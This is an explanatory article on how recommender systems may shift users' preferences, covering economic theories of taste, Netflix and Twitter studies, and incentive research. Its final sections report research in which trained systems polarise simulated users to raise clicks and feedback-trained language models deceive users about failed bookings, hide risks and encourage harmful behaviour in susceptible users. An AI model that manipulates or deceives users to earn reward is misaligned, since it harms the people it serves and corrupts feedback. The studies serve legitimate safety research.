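# Preference drift under AI recommendation systems and its long-run effects on human well-being

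## How recommendation systems can change what people want

A recommender system is software that chooses which items or actions to suggest to a person. Examples include the program that orders a video feed and an AI assistant that answers a question about which laptop to buy. Developers usually build these systems to learn what people like and supply it. But what people watch, read and buy also affects what they like, so a system that serves someone for months or years may help shape their tastes.

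Preference drift is any change over time in how a person ranks options. Age, company and habit can all cause it. The induced shift is the part of the drift that would not have happened without the recommender. It is hard to isolate, and it raises a problem that better data alone will not solve. People often judge whether a recommender is good for its users by asking whether those users get what they prefer. If the recommender has changed what they prefer, it has also changed the standard used to judge it.

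### The recommendation loop

Most recommenders run in a loop. The system predicts how a person will respond to each available item, shows the items with the best predictions, records what the person does, and retrains on that data. These systems usually optimise for engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time and return visits.

Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, a public account of how Instagram orders its short videos (updated in November 2025), describes the first half of the loop. The software gathers candidate videos, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 100. Further models then predict what the viewer will do with each one, such as comment, reshare it, follow its author, leave within three seconds, or watch more of it than 95% of the people who watched videos of the same length. The system turns these predictions into a score and puts the videos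 in order. The feed on X works similarly. When the company released its code in January 2026, the trade outlet PPC Land reported that the system ranks everything by the predicted probability of engagement.

The second half of the loop can run very fast. For years, engineers at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou fed responses to live streams back into training every five minutes. They found this too slow to catch a stream whose click rate was climbing, so they cut the interval to 30 seconds, as described in *Moment&Cross* (2024).

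The feedback loop between a recommendation system and its users can affect both the system's model and the users' preferences. The system collects responses only to items it shows, so the model retrains on a sample that its own earlier choices selected. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, calls this an "ML model" feedback loop. It can cause errors even when a viewer's tastes stay the same. For example, if the system never shows her opera, it never collects evidence that she likes it. In an "individual" feedback loop, users change their preferences in response to the suggestions. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models the loop mathematically. For every user, item and moment, it tracks both the system's estimate of how relevant the item is to the user and the user's own intrinsic preference for it. Keeping these scores separate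 distinguishes errors in the system's estimate from changes in the user's preference.

Many recommendation methods do not account for that second movement. Matrix factorisation, a classic technique, starts from a table with a cell for each user's rating of each item. Nearly all the cells are blank, and the method fills them in by assuming that each has one fixed true value. Meta acknowledges in its overview of its ranking systems that interests may change over time. Frequent retraining lets a model follow those changes, but that is a different task from working out how much of the change the model caused.

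### Preferences, and three things that resemble them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks X above Y. Utility is a number that represents how highly an option ranks in a given set of preferences. It need not measure pleasure or any other feeling, and it has no meaning apart from those preferences. Well-being is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers have long disputed whether well-being is the same thing as having one's preferences satisfied.

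Nobody can observe a preference directly. A revealed preference is the ranking that an observer infers from what a person chooses. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices and drop the reference to mental states altogether, but most economists did not go that far with him. Preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, and people also choose out of habit, tradition or moral commitment, sometimes against their own interest. Clicks, however, are plentiful. According to Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, industry has widely abandoned systems that draw on users' stated ratings, because they predict behaviour less well. (Stated views have not vanished entirely: one of Instagram's predictions is whether a viewer would press "Interested" if the button appeared.)

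Logs record behaviour, which can change for several reasons. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulates shoppers in an online store whose recommender periodically retrains on their purchases. Individual shoppers began buying a broader range of products, while demand across the store became concentrated on fewer products. Both results measure purchases, so they don't show what shoppers would prefer to have.

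Often a change in beliefs is enough to explain a change in behaviour. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tested this on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not host them. For each of more than 1,000 users, they grouped the 750 films with the highest predicted ratings into trios of nearly equal appeal. In each trio, they randomly chose one film that the site could recommend, one that they could ask about in a survey without recommending it, and one to leave alone. Over six months, in the trios where a survey question or a recommendation occurred, users watched about 1.2% of the films left alone. Bringing a film to a user's attention through the survey added 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it added about another 1.8.

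Much of that extra effect seems to come from information. Users visited a film's details page far more often when it was recommended. When they had been unsure how good a film was, a recommendation also reduced their uncertainty and moved their expectations towards the site's predicted rating, though Aridor and colleagues found no such effect averaged over all films. A user who wants a good thriller and learns that a film is one may now rank it above another film without any change in her tastes. The experiment did not test whether users' underlying tastes changed, and its main results can be explained without such a change.

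Mood is a third candidate. In an experiment published in 2014, researchers altered the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users without their knowledge and detected slight shifts in emotional state. Rebecca Lemov, a historian of science, discusses the experiment in the Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, a set of expert comments from September 2026. The researchers inferred the users' moods from their subsequent behaviour, as there is little other evidence to go on. A low mood can change what a person clicks on without changing what she prefers once the mood has passed.

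The remaining kind of change is in the basic ranking itself, which no new fact explains. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences gives several kinds of evidence that this happens: appetites vary with hormones and blood sugar, adults remember loving things that now bore them, and ideas such as refining one's taste make little sense if taste cannot change. Some theorists have doubted that it ever happens and attribute every apparent case to a change in information or circumstances. Even if tastes can change, a change in someone's feed is easily mistaken for a change in taste. In the same Harvard Gazette piece, the education researcher Emily Weinstein describes a 17-year-old whose feed had filled up with prom posts. "I don't think it really changes how I feel about prom itself," the girl told her. She may be right, although people do not always judge accurately whether their own preferences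 have drifted.

One of these changes can also lead to another. Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour and preference cause each other, because people do what they like and also come to like what they do. A recommender designed only to shift behaviour can therefore shift tastes too, without any persuasion. This makes the logs very hard to interpret. A rising click rate, for example, fits three explanations listed in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) that a developer would struggle to tell apart: the system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that score well.

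### A viewer and twenty clips

Suppose a viewer starts with a weight of 0.50 on short clips and 0.50 on documentaries, where the weight is the utility she gets from one video of that kind. Each clip the system shows her moves her weight on clips 5% of the remaining distance towards 1, and her weight on documentaries falls by the same amount. The first clip raises her weight on clips from 0.50 to 0.525. The second raises it slightly less, to about 0.549, because less distance remains. After *n* clips the weight is 1 − 0.50 × 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.70 after ten clips and about 0.82 after twenty.

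One more clip, no better than the first, is now worth 0.82 by her new tastes and 0.50 by her old ones. All twenty clips together were worth 10.0 by the tastes she began with and 16.4 by the tastes she ended with. The total is 13.6 if each clip counts at the weight she held just before watching it. The arithmetic gives no reason to pick one of these totals over the others.

The viewer may have acquired a taste, as people do for coffee or chess, and now get more out of something she used to find middling. Or her standards may have changed, raising the score without making her any better off. Asking her afterwards can't settle which happened, because twenty documentaries would have shifted her tastes just as far in the other direction. She would then have rated documentaries at 0.82 and looked back on that run with equal approval.

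The 5% is invented for the arithmetic, but Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) use the same rule in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, except that their step shrinks over time to reflect the idea that early experiences shape tastes the most. Their model also includes the recommender's choices, which a fixed run of twenty clips leaves out. At each step, the system picks an item at random, with better odds for items it estimates the user will like. It then collects a noisy response and refits its estimate to all the responses so far. This method treats the user's tastes as fixed, even though they move towards whatever she has just seen.

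The outcome then depends heavily on how strongly the odds favour the system's current best guess. Suppose the clip viewer's weight is 0.82 and the system has estimated her weights correctly. If it favours the best guess only mildly (a parameter value of 1), she sees clips about 66% of the time, which is too seldom to sustain her weight, so on average it falls back towards 0.50. With the parameter at 5, she sees clips 96% of the time and her weight keeps rising. This is a toy case of a more general finding by Lankireddy and colleagues that algorithms can polarise users' tastes when they rely more heavily on what they have already learned. Nothing in the program is designed to change anyone's tastes. Lankireddy and colleagues also show that under certain conditions the system still learns users' preferences correctly despite its false assumption, so accurate predictions are not evidence that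 it left those preferences unchanged.

### What would count as a gain

Whether the viewer is better off depends partly on what well-being is. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. They would ask how the viewer felt during the clips and afterwards, and the rise to 0.82 would matter to them only if she enjoyed herself more. According to desire theories, a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. The viewer's case is hardest to judge on these theories because she wanted one thing at the start and another at the end. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy. A defender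 of such a list would ask whether the clips displaced the documentaries, a phone call to a friend or nothing much.

Pleasure and the objective list thus offer standards of well-being that need not change when preferences do, but both have problems. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, and critics of objective lists find it élitist to tell someone that a thing is good for her when she neither wants nor enjoys it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* attributes the present dominance of desire theories to welfare economics, whose practitioners turned to preferences because choices can reveal them, while feelings can't be observed directly. Recommender developers rely on choices for much the same practical reason, so the most convenient standard is also the most vulnerable to preference drift.

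Parfit describes an extreme case, a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a powerful desire for another dose every morning, with severe suffering for anyone who goes without. The drug is free and will never run out. Someone who starts taking it will satisfy a strong desire every day for life, and by a simple tally of satisfied desires, that is a great success. Yet hardly anyone would see a reason to start. The clip viewer's case is milder and less clear, because she may well enjoy the clips.

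Some economists take people's preferences as given and treat their choices as the best available evidence of their welfare. Others also take preferences as given but think engagement is a poor measure of them, since people often click on things they would rather not have seen. Several AI researchers worry more about training, which can reward a system for changing the people who use it. Another view is that small biases in advice add up over many conversations, even when developers intend no steering. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker argued that welfare remains measurable when tastes adapt, if they adapt in a particular way. The social theorist Jon Elster argued that when people's wants have shrunk to fit their limited options, those wants may be a poor guide to how well their lives are going.

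## Two views that take preferences as given: choices show welfare, or engagement misreads it

Suppose someone lets a music service play her jazz for six months and ends up wanting much more of it. Some economists would deny that her tastes changed at all, even though this looks like preference drift. If they are right, the problem of judging her well-being by a changing standard largely disappears, and her choices remain good evidence of what is good for her.

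### Acquired skill under stable tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977) made the boldest version of this case in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"). They proposed that tastes are stable over time and similar between people, and compared them to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year. In their view, an economist who attributes new behaviour to new tastes has given up too early and should look for a change in prices or incomes. They conceded that nobody could prove their proposal directly, and asked readers to judge it by how much behaviour it explains.

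Stigler and Becker's method relies on a broad notion of price. In their theory, people combine the goods they buy with time and skill to produce the things they want. They get utility only from those things, and their tastes rank them. For example, how much music appreciation a listener produces depends on how long she listens and how well she has trained her ear. Stigler and Becker treat that training as a stock of "consumption capital", which grows as she listens. If an hour of jazz gave her one unit of appreciation at the start and gives her two after six months, the price of a unit has fallen from sixty minutes of listening to thirty. She consumes more appreciation because its price has fallen, while her ranking of it against everything else stays the same.

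So a listener who grows into a genre has invested in it, and the early hours, when she got little out of the music, were partly a payment towards the later ones. Italian survey data discussed in *Demand*, a chapter that covers how people cultivate a taste for music, fit this idea. People who take part in musical activities listen to all kinds of music, while non-musicians mostly stick to popular music. (Of course, people with wide tastes may also be the ones who take up an instrument.)

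Under this theory, 13.6 is the right one of the three totals for the viewer who watched twenty clips, if her weight on clips measures how much she could enjoy one at that moment. Her falling weight on documentaries then means that her skill at enjoying them is declining from disuse, which counts as a loss.

Stigler and Becker treat harmful habits the same way, except that past consumption reduces the capital instead of building it. The euphoria a user gets from heroin reduces the euphoria he gets from later doses. If he won't settle for much less, he takes more and more heroin while getting less euphoria. They argue that if he foresaw this and started anyway, he has more utility than he would if someone had stopped him.

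Stigler and Becker's account of advertising is the part of their argument closest to recommendation. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertisers create wants. Stigler and Becker replied that advertisers supply knowledge about a product. A buyer who expects more from each unit in effect pays a lower price for what she wants from it. This fits the MovieLens experiment, in which much of a recommendation's effect seemed to come from information. But Stigler and Becker allow that the knowledge may be "real or fancied". A misleading recommendation can raise demand just as a truthful one can, so even if someone's tastes are stable, her choices are good evidence of her welfare only if her beliefs are roughly right.

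### Rational addiction

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy 1988) developed this approach into a model of lifetime choice. At each moment a person's utility is u(y, c, S), where c is her consumption of the habit-forming good, y is her consumption of everything else, and S is a stock built up by her past consumption of the good. In the simplest version the stock changes at the rate c − δS, so current consumption adds to it while a fixed share, δ, fades per unit of time. If she listens to ten hours of jazz a week and a tenth of the stock fades each week, the stock settles at 100 hours.

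The consumer chooses the lifetime path of consumption that maximizes her utility within her budget, discounting future utility at a rate σ. The full price of each unit she consumes is therefore its market price plus the value of any later harm or minus the value of any later benefit. The full price of jazz is lower than its market price, and the full price of cigarettes is higher.

Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if consuming more now leads her to consume more later. In the version of the model that they solve, this happens when

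(σ + 2δ) × a > b

where *a* is how much a larger stock raises the value of consuming a little more now, and *b* is how quickly the value of further stock falls as the stock grows. Both include effects on earnings as well as enjoyment. Impatience and fast fading make addiction more likely because they reduce the weight of later consequences. When the effect is strong enough there is a tipping point. Someone who starts above it consumes more and more, and someone who starts below it drifts down to nothing. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why people tend to smoke either a fair amount or not at all.

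A small push from a recommender system could move a user past the tipping point and onto the path to heavy use. Every choice she made from then on would be the best one open to her, given the stock she had. But if the good is harmful and she passed the tipping point before she understood the consequences, she is still worse off than she would have been without the push. So even on a theory this favorable to choice, her later choices may show only that she is making the best of her situation.

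The theory also has a very weak standard of rationality. Becker and Murphy openly allow very heavy discounting, and someone who ignores the future altogether can still count as rational. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* provides some evidence that people do look ahead. It fits demand equations to data on adults in a US health survey, and the estimates favour a model in which smokers consider the future over one in which they don't. But a smoker can look ahead and still wish that she wanted cigarettes less. Jon Elster has raised this objection to the whole framework, arguing that many addicts are ambivalent and want more self-control, which would be odd if they were carrying out their own best plan.

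### The evidence from Netflix

Two studies of Netflix, both by researchers who worked for the company, support the choice-based view more directly. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the viewing that recommendations cause from the viewing that would have happened anyway. They fitted a model of daily choices to 35 days of viewing by about two million US subscribers. In the model, the chance that a subscriber plays a title depends on how well it suits her, estimated from everything she has watched so far, plus a bonus if it appears prominently on her homepage. Netflix varies some recommendations at random in order to learn, so similar users see different titles. This let the researchers estimate the bonus separately from how well a title suits the subscriber.

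They then checked the model against an experiment. For five weeks, Netflix nudged the recommendations of eight groups of about a million users each, showing each group more titles from one category, such as films or scripted shows, and fewer from outside it. The researchers fitted the model to a control group and used it to predict how viewing would shift between titles in the other eight. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

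They then used the model to estimate how other recommenders would affect engagement on Netflix, defined here as the chance that a user plays anything on a given day. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%, showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce it by 12%, and basic matrix factorisation, the kind of method Netflix used a decade ago, would reduce it by 4%. These figures come from simulations, since the experiment tested the model but not the alternative recommenders.

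Zielnicki and colleagues compared Netflix users who were targeted with a recommendation against average users who did not see it, and found that most of the difference in viewing came from matching titles to people. About 51% of the difference arose because Netflix had picked people who were more likely to watch the title anyway, and another 42% because those people responded more strongly to the recommendation. The effect a recommendation would have on an average user accounted for only 7%. These results are as expected from a system that finds things people already like, and they fit poorly with the idea that prominent placement alone can sell a viewer anything.

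*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the starting recommender, while the other received each improvement as engineers released it. The second group watched 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more distinct titles. Their viewing shifted from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, although none of the improvements aimed to do that. They also watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter) and gave 0.57% more positive "thumbs" ratings. These changes are small, but they come from two months of routine work on a system that Netflix has been refining for twenty years.

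The ratings are the most useful of these results for judging welfare, because a thumbs-up is an opinion about a title and not just more viewing. However, positive ratings fell slightly as a share of everything people played, and so did the share of titles watched for half an hour. Aridor, Chou and colleagues judge the average title to be of comparable quality and suggest that the better recommender led people to try extra titles they cared about less.

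Neither study measured well-being. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about it because different mechanisms could produce the same viewing and have different implications for welfare. A defender of the choice-based view can still point out that Netflix trains its system on signals that predict whether members will stay, and that paying for another month is a more considered decision than letting the next episode play.

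### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Many critics of engagement also believe that people have real and fairly stable interests, but they doubt that behaviour on a platform reveals them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

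Their model assumes a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. The user has two selves. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each post or video while she is interested, and she stays interested after each item with probability *q*. Whatever else she could be doing is worth *W* per item. The impulsive self cares only about the current item. Each item grips her with probability *p*, and when it does, she moves to the next one without deciding whether to continue. The reflective self can leave only when an item fails to grip the impulsive self. But she decides whether to open the app, and she anticipates how her impulsive self will behave.

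A session therefore has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains *v* − *W* per item, and this phase lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Then she is done, but she can't leave until an item fails to grip her. This takes *p*/(1 − *p*) further items on average, each of which costs her *W* and gives her nothing. Adding the two phases together gives

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

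expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Because of the last term in each formula, a stronger grip lengthens the session and lowers its value. Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 3 and *q* is 0.8, and the platform gradually moves towards more gripping content that is otherwise no better or worse.

| Chance that an item grips her (*p*) | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
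| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stops opening the app) | 0 |

A company that tracked only session length would see it almost triple and count each change as an improvement, until the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often the platform's heaviest users. But Becker and Murphy also predict that people end strong addictions abruptly, as part of a rational plan, so an observer can't tell which theory is right just by seeing heavy users suddenly leave.

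More engagement can be good for users in this model, because gripping content may also be better. If *v* rises along with *p*, from 3 towards 4, utility at first rises too, and peaks at about 11.5 with sessions of about six items. But session length keeps growing after that, so a platform that maximised engagement would extend sessions to nearly 20 items, where utility has fallen to zero.

The harm doesn't require impulse, either. When *p* is 0, replacing the original content with content that holds her interest for longer (*q* = 0.9) but gives her half as much per item (*v* = 1.5) doubles sessions to ten items and halves utility to 5. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos replacing one short video that would have been enough. They prove that, in their model, whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content,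 it either has a stronger grip or combines longer interest with lower value.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company could find out which situation it is in by surveying users about their satisfaction or inserting breaks, among other methods. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, the content was probably holding them by impulse. Surveys can mislead if they only compare long sessions with short ones. In the second row of the table, users would report more satisfaction after longer sessions, because their interest lasted in most long sessions. Yet the change that made sessions longer on average reduced utility from 10 to 9. To detect that loss, the company would have to survey users with and without the change.

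It could also count how many people come back, since the reflective self controls that decision. This gives some support to Netflix's attention to whether members stay. But the user in the table comes back whether her utility is 1 or 10, so her return shows only that the service is better than going without it.

The model also depends on a value judgment, because Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual preferences and the impulsive self as an obstacle to them. This assumption fits the chip eater, and field studies have found self-control problems in people's use of social media. The assumption is less obviously right for someone who plans every day to spend the evening on self-improvement and is happier when she abandons the plan.

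### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with what users said. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for each person, hiding them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

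Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets were also much angrier. Across all topics, the algorithm selected more tweets that attacked the reader's political opponents, and its tweets left readers with a lower opinion of those opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so for politics, at least, it was increasing use while showing people tweets they said they wanted less.

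This is good evidence that engagement and stated preference can differ, but not that engagement is generally a poor guide to what people say they want. Overall, the algorithm's selection did about as well as the chronological feed, or slightly better. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users at large, and they considered tweets one at a time rather than scrolling as they normally would.

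People's stated preferences are not always wiser than their choices, either. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's stated preferences. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Stated preferences favoured people's own side, so a platform that relied on them might show users even more of what they already believe. Milli and colleagues caution that the pool of tweets was small, and that users might welcome civil tweets from opponents if there were more to choose from.

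A newer experiment suggests that platforms may gain less from divisive material than they think. Researchers tested two feed algorithms on the social network Bluesky around the 2024 US election. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), the engagement-based algorithm amplified moral and emotional posts, among others. One of the researchers told MediaCat that the experiment had not shown people getting bored and leaving when the algorithm changed, and that the trade-off between engagement and less divisive content may be overstated.

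### If the tastes themselves move

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats users as static, and that habit formation may play a large part in overuse. The Twitter audit is similarly limited because it captured one moment. Over a longer period, the algorithm affects which accounts people follow, so even the chronological feed partly reflects what the algorithm showed them earlier. The Netflix model allows preferences to change as people watch, but it estimates them from viewing histories that Netflix's recommendations helped create. Some of what it counts as a subscriber's own taste may therefore be a shift caused by recommendations in an earlier year.

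Stigler and Becker answer that what looks like a new taste is a new skill, but they could say this about almost any change. Lankireddy and colleagues mention a person who discovers her new favourite album through a recommender. Her listening record would look much the same whether she had trained her ear or come to want something new. The idea of investment also fits best when the investor chooses how to spend her time. When a recommender selects most of what she hears, she may build up a large stock of consumption capital without planning to.

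In the two-selves model, the user for whom items grip with probability 0.9 gets 1 unit of utility from a session of 14 items. Suppose that after a year on the platform her reflective self values each item at 4 instead of 3, although the content is no better. Her sessions are still 14 items long, because session length does not depend on *v* as long as she keeps coming back. Her utility per session has risen from 1 to 6, and in a survey she would sincerely report a great improvement, even though the same session is still worth 1 by the values she held a year earlier.

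## The view that training can reward a system for changing its users

The platform also benefits from that user's new tastes. With her old values, she would stop opening the app if the chance of an item gripping her rose from 0.9 to 0.93. With her new values, she would stay, and her sessions would grow from 14 items to about 18. Some AI researchers worry that training a system on engagement could produce gains like this without anyone at the company planning them.

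The argument is that some people are easier to predict or satisfy than others, and the same person can be easier at some times than at others. Recommendations may be able to shift a user's tastes from ones that are hard to serve to ones that are easier. The training objective measures only the user's response, so a click counts the same whether the system found something she liked or changed her until she liked it. Changing the user can therefore raise the system's score. An influence incentive is a feature of a training objective that rewards a system for changing the person it serves.

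The reward for changing someone usually comes later, so it matters how many future responses the training counts. Myopic systems train on the immediate response only, while long-horizon systems train on the total response over many future steps. Suppose a viewer starts out finishing 55% of the documentaries she is shown and 45% of the clips. Documentaries don't change her tastes, but each clip she is shown closes 5% of the gap between her chance of finishing a clip and 100%. A myopic system with accurate estimates of these odds will always show documentaries, and she will finish 11 out of 20 on average. A long-horizon system can do better by showing only clips. She is less likely to finish each of the first four clips than a documentary, but the expected total is higher from the tenth clip onward, and after 20 clips she will have finished about 12.9 on average.

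A myopic system can also change users' tastes, as the model by Lankireddy and colleagues shows, but it would never recommend something less likely to get a response today in order to change those tastes.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning system will act on an incentive to change its own inputs. They call such a change auto-induced distributional shift. A recommender's inputs come from its users, so the shift can happen because different people start using the service or because the same people start wanting different things. Neither is bad in itself. A good collision alarm, for example, changes its own data by making collisions rarer.

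Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise the system's score. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and experience, the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. An incentive to change users may be present but not revealed in a recommender that trains only on the next click, because its training never connects today's recommendations with next month's clicks. Krueger and colleagues warn that a developer who changes the training method but keeps the same performance measure could reveal the incentive by accident.

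They built two very simple tests to demonstrate this. In the supervised-learning test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and it is scored by squared error. The best guess for both is zero. But if its guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. Guessing just over 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes the first number's variance from the expected error on the next step. A learner passes if it keeps guessing near zero.

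The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. Always cooperating yields 0 points per round and always defecting yields −0.5, but the training counts only the current round, so a properly myopic learner should defect.

Learners trained with ordinary methods passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues also tried adding population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The learners then often failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement.

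One reason is that selection works over a longer period than the training inside each learner. Each learner has its own copy of the environment, so one that has been cooperating now benefits from the better conditions it created, and the selection step copies it. This can't be the whole explanation, because learners also failed when selection happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation also contributes. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so cooperation tends to coincide with high scores even though it lowers the current score.

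Two control experiments support these explanations. When a different algorithm did the outer selection, learners failed only if that algorithm took more than one step into account, which fits the first explanation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, has no outer selection, yet it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. This fits the second explanation, but Q-learning always defected without a starting point that the researchers had set up by hand.

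Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through the copies of the environment. When a learner makes a sacrifice to improve its environment, the next learner gets the benefit. In both tests, context swapping cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen under ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20% in the prisoner's dilemma with ten learners and selection at every step.

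### A simulated news recommender

The same researchers then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict clicks. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender predicts what she will click, and an article goes in the top position. Readers of her type always become more interested in that article's topic. They also become more or less likely to use the site, depending on how much they like the article.

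With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner. The readership and the readers' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Better recommenders might have larger effects anyway, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those with population-based training had caused more change above 60% accuracy but less below it, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

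After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. A site can therefore make its audience easier to predict by driving people away, without changing anyone's tastes. An analyst who looked only at readers' average interests could mistake these departures for preference drift.

Context swapping had no significant effect here on the amount of change under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the site become different over time, so what works in one may not work in another. Context swapping relies on interchangeable environments, and real audiences are unlikely to stay interchangeable for long.

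### Two definitions of user tampering

Population-based training revealed the incentive by accident, but reinforcement learning is usually designed to pursue long-term reward. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) examines what this means for the user, using a causal diagram that links each recommendation to the recorded responses, and the responses to the reward. The diagram also includes the user's actual interests, which the system can't observe. To show why these belong in the diagram, the paper describes two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Alice is therefore more likely to click on an article about federal politics, even though their records are identical.

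In the finished diagram, a recommendation can lead to reward in two ways. It can prompt a response directly, as the designers intended, or it can change the user's interests, which change her later responses and so the later reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering as *learnable* when the system can increase its expected reward by affecting the user's interests.

A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation, but a company can't make it with real users because it can't stop recommendations from affecting them while it trains a second system.

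Kasirzadeh and Evans demonstrated exploitation with five simulated users, who each received 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The system earned one point per click. Whenever a partisan user saw an article from the opposing side, her chance of clicking on her own side's articles rose, up to a limit of 75%.

With four of the five users, a Q-learning system learned a strategy with three phases. It spent roughly the first quarter of the articles identifying which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed her articles from the other side, although she rarely clicked on them. By the second half she had become more partisan, and the system showed her articles from her own side. The fifth user was a centrist whose tastes couldn't be shifted this way, and the system showed her what she liked.

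The strategy works because the early losses are smaller than the later gains. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Showing her seven right-wing articles in place of left-wing ones therefore loses about 2.1 clicks. If those articles raise her chance of clicking on a left-wing article to the 75% limit, the fifteen left-wing articles in the second half bring in about 5.3 extra clicks.

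A simpler system, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy when a safer one did about as well. But about three of those ten random articles would come from the opposing side, so the simpler system also benefited from some polarisation.

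They see no easy solution. A developer could score recommendations against a fixed model of the user's original tastes, but the system would then serve her badly if she became interested in politics for her own reasons. A better remedy has to separate natural changes from those the system induces, and other researchers have tried to estimate the induced changes and penalise the system for them.

### Language models trained on user feedback

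Training AI assistants on users' reactions can create a similar incentive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and had the simulated users rate its replies. They then retrained the model, using the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative examples, and repeated the process.

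Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the model encouraged users to drink, gamble or steal when they wanted to hear that doing so was fine. As a booking assistant with a tool that always failed, it told users their bookings had gone through or tried to talk them out of the trip. When users asked whether to try something risky, it left out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.

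Williams and colleagues then made the therapy users more realistic by letting only some of them reward harmful encouragement. Even when these susceptible users were 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The susceptible users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In another version, the only difference was the user's favourite colour, and the model still learned to target people who liked red.

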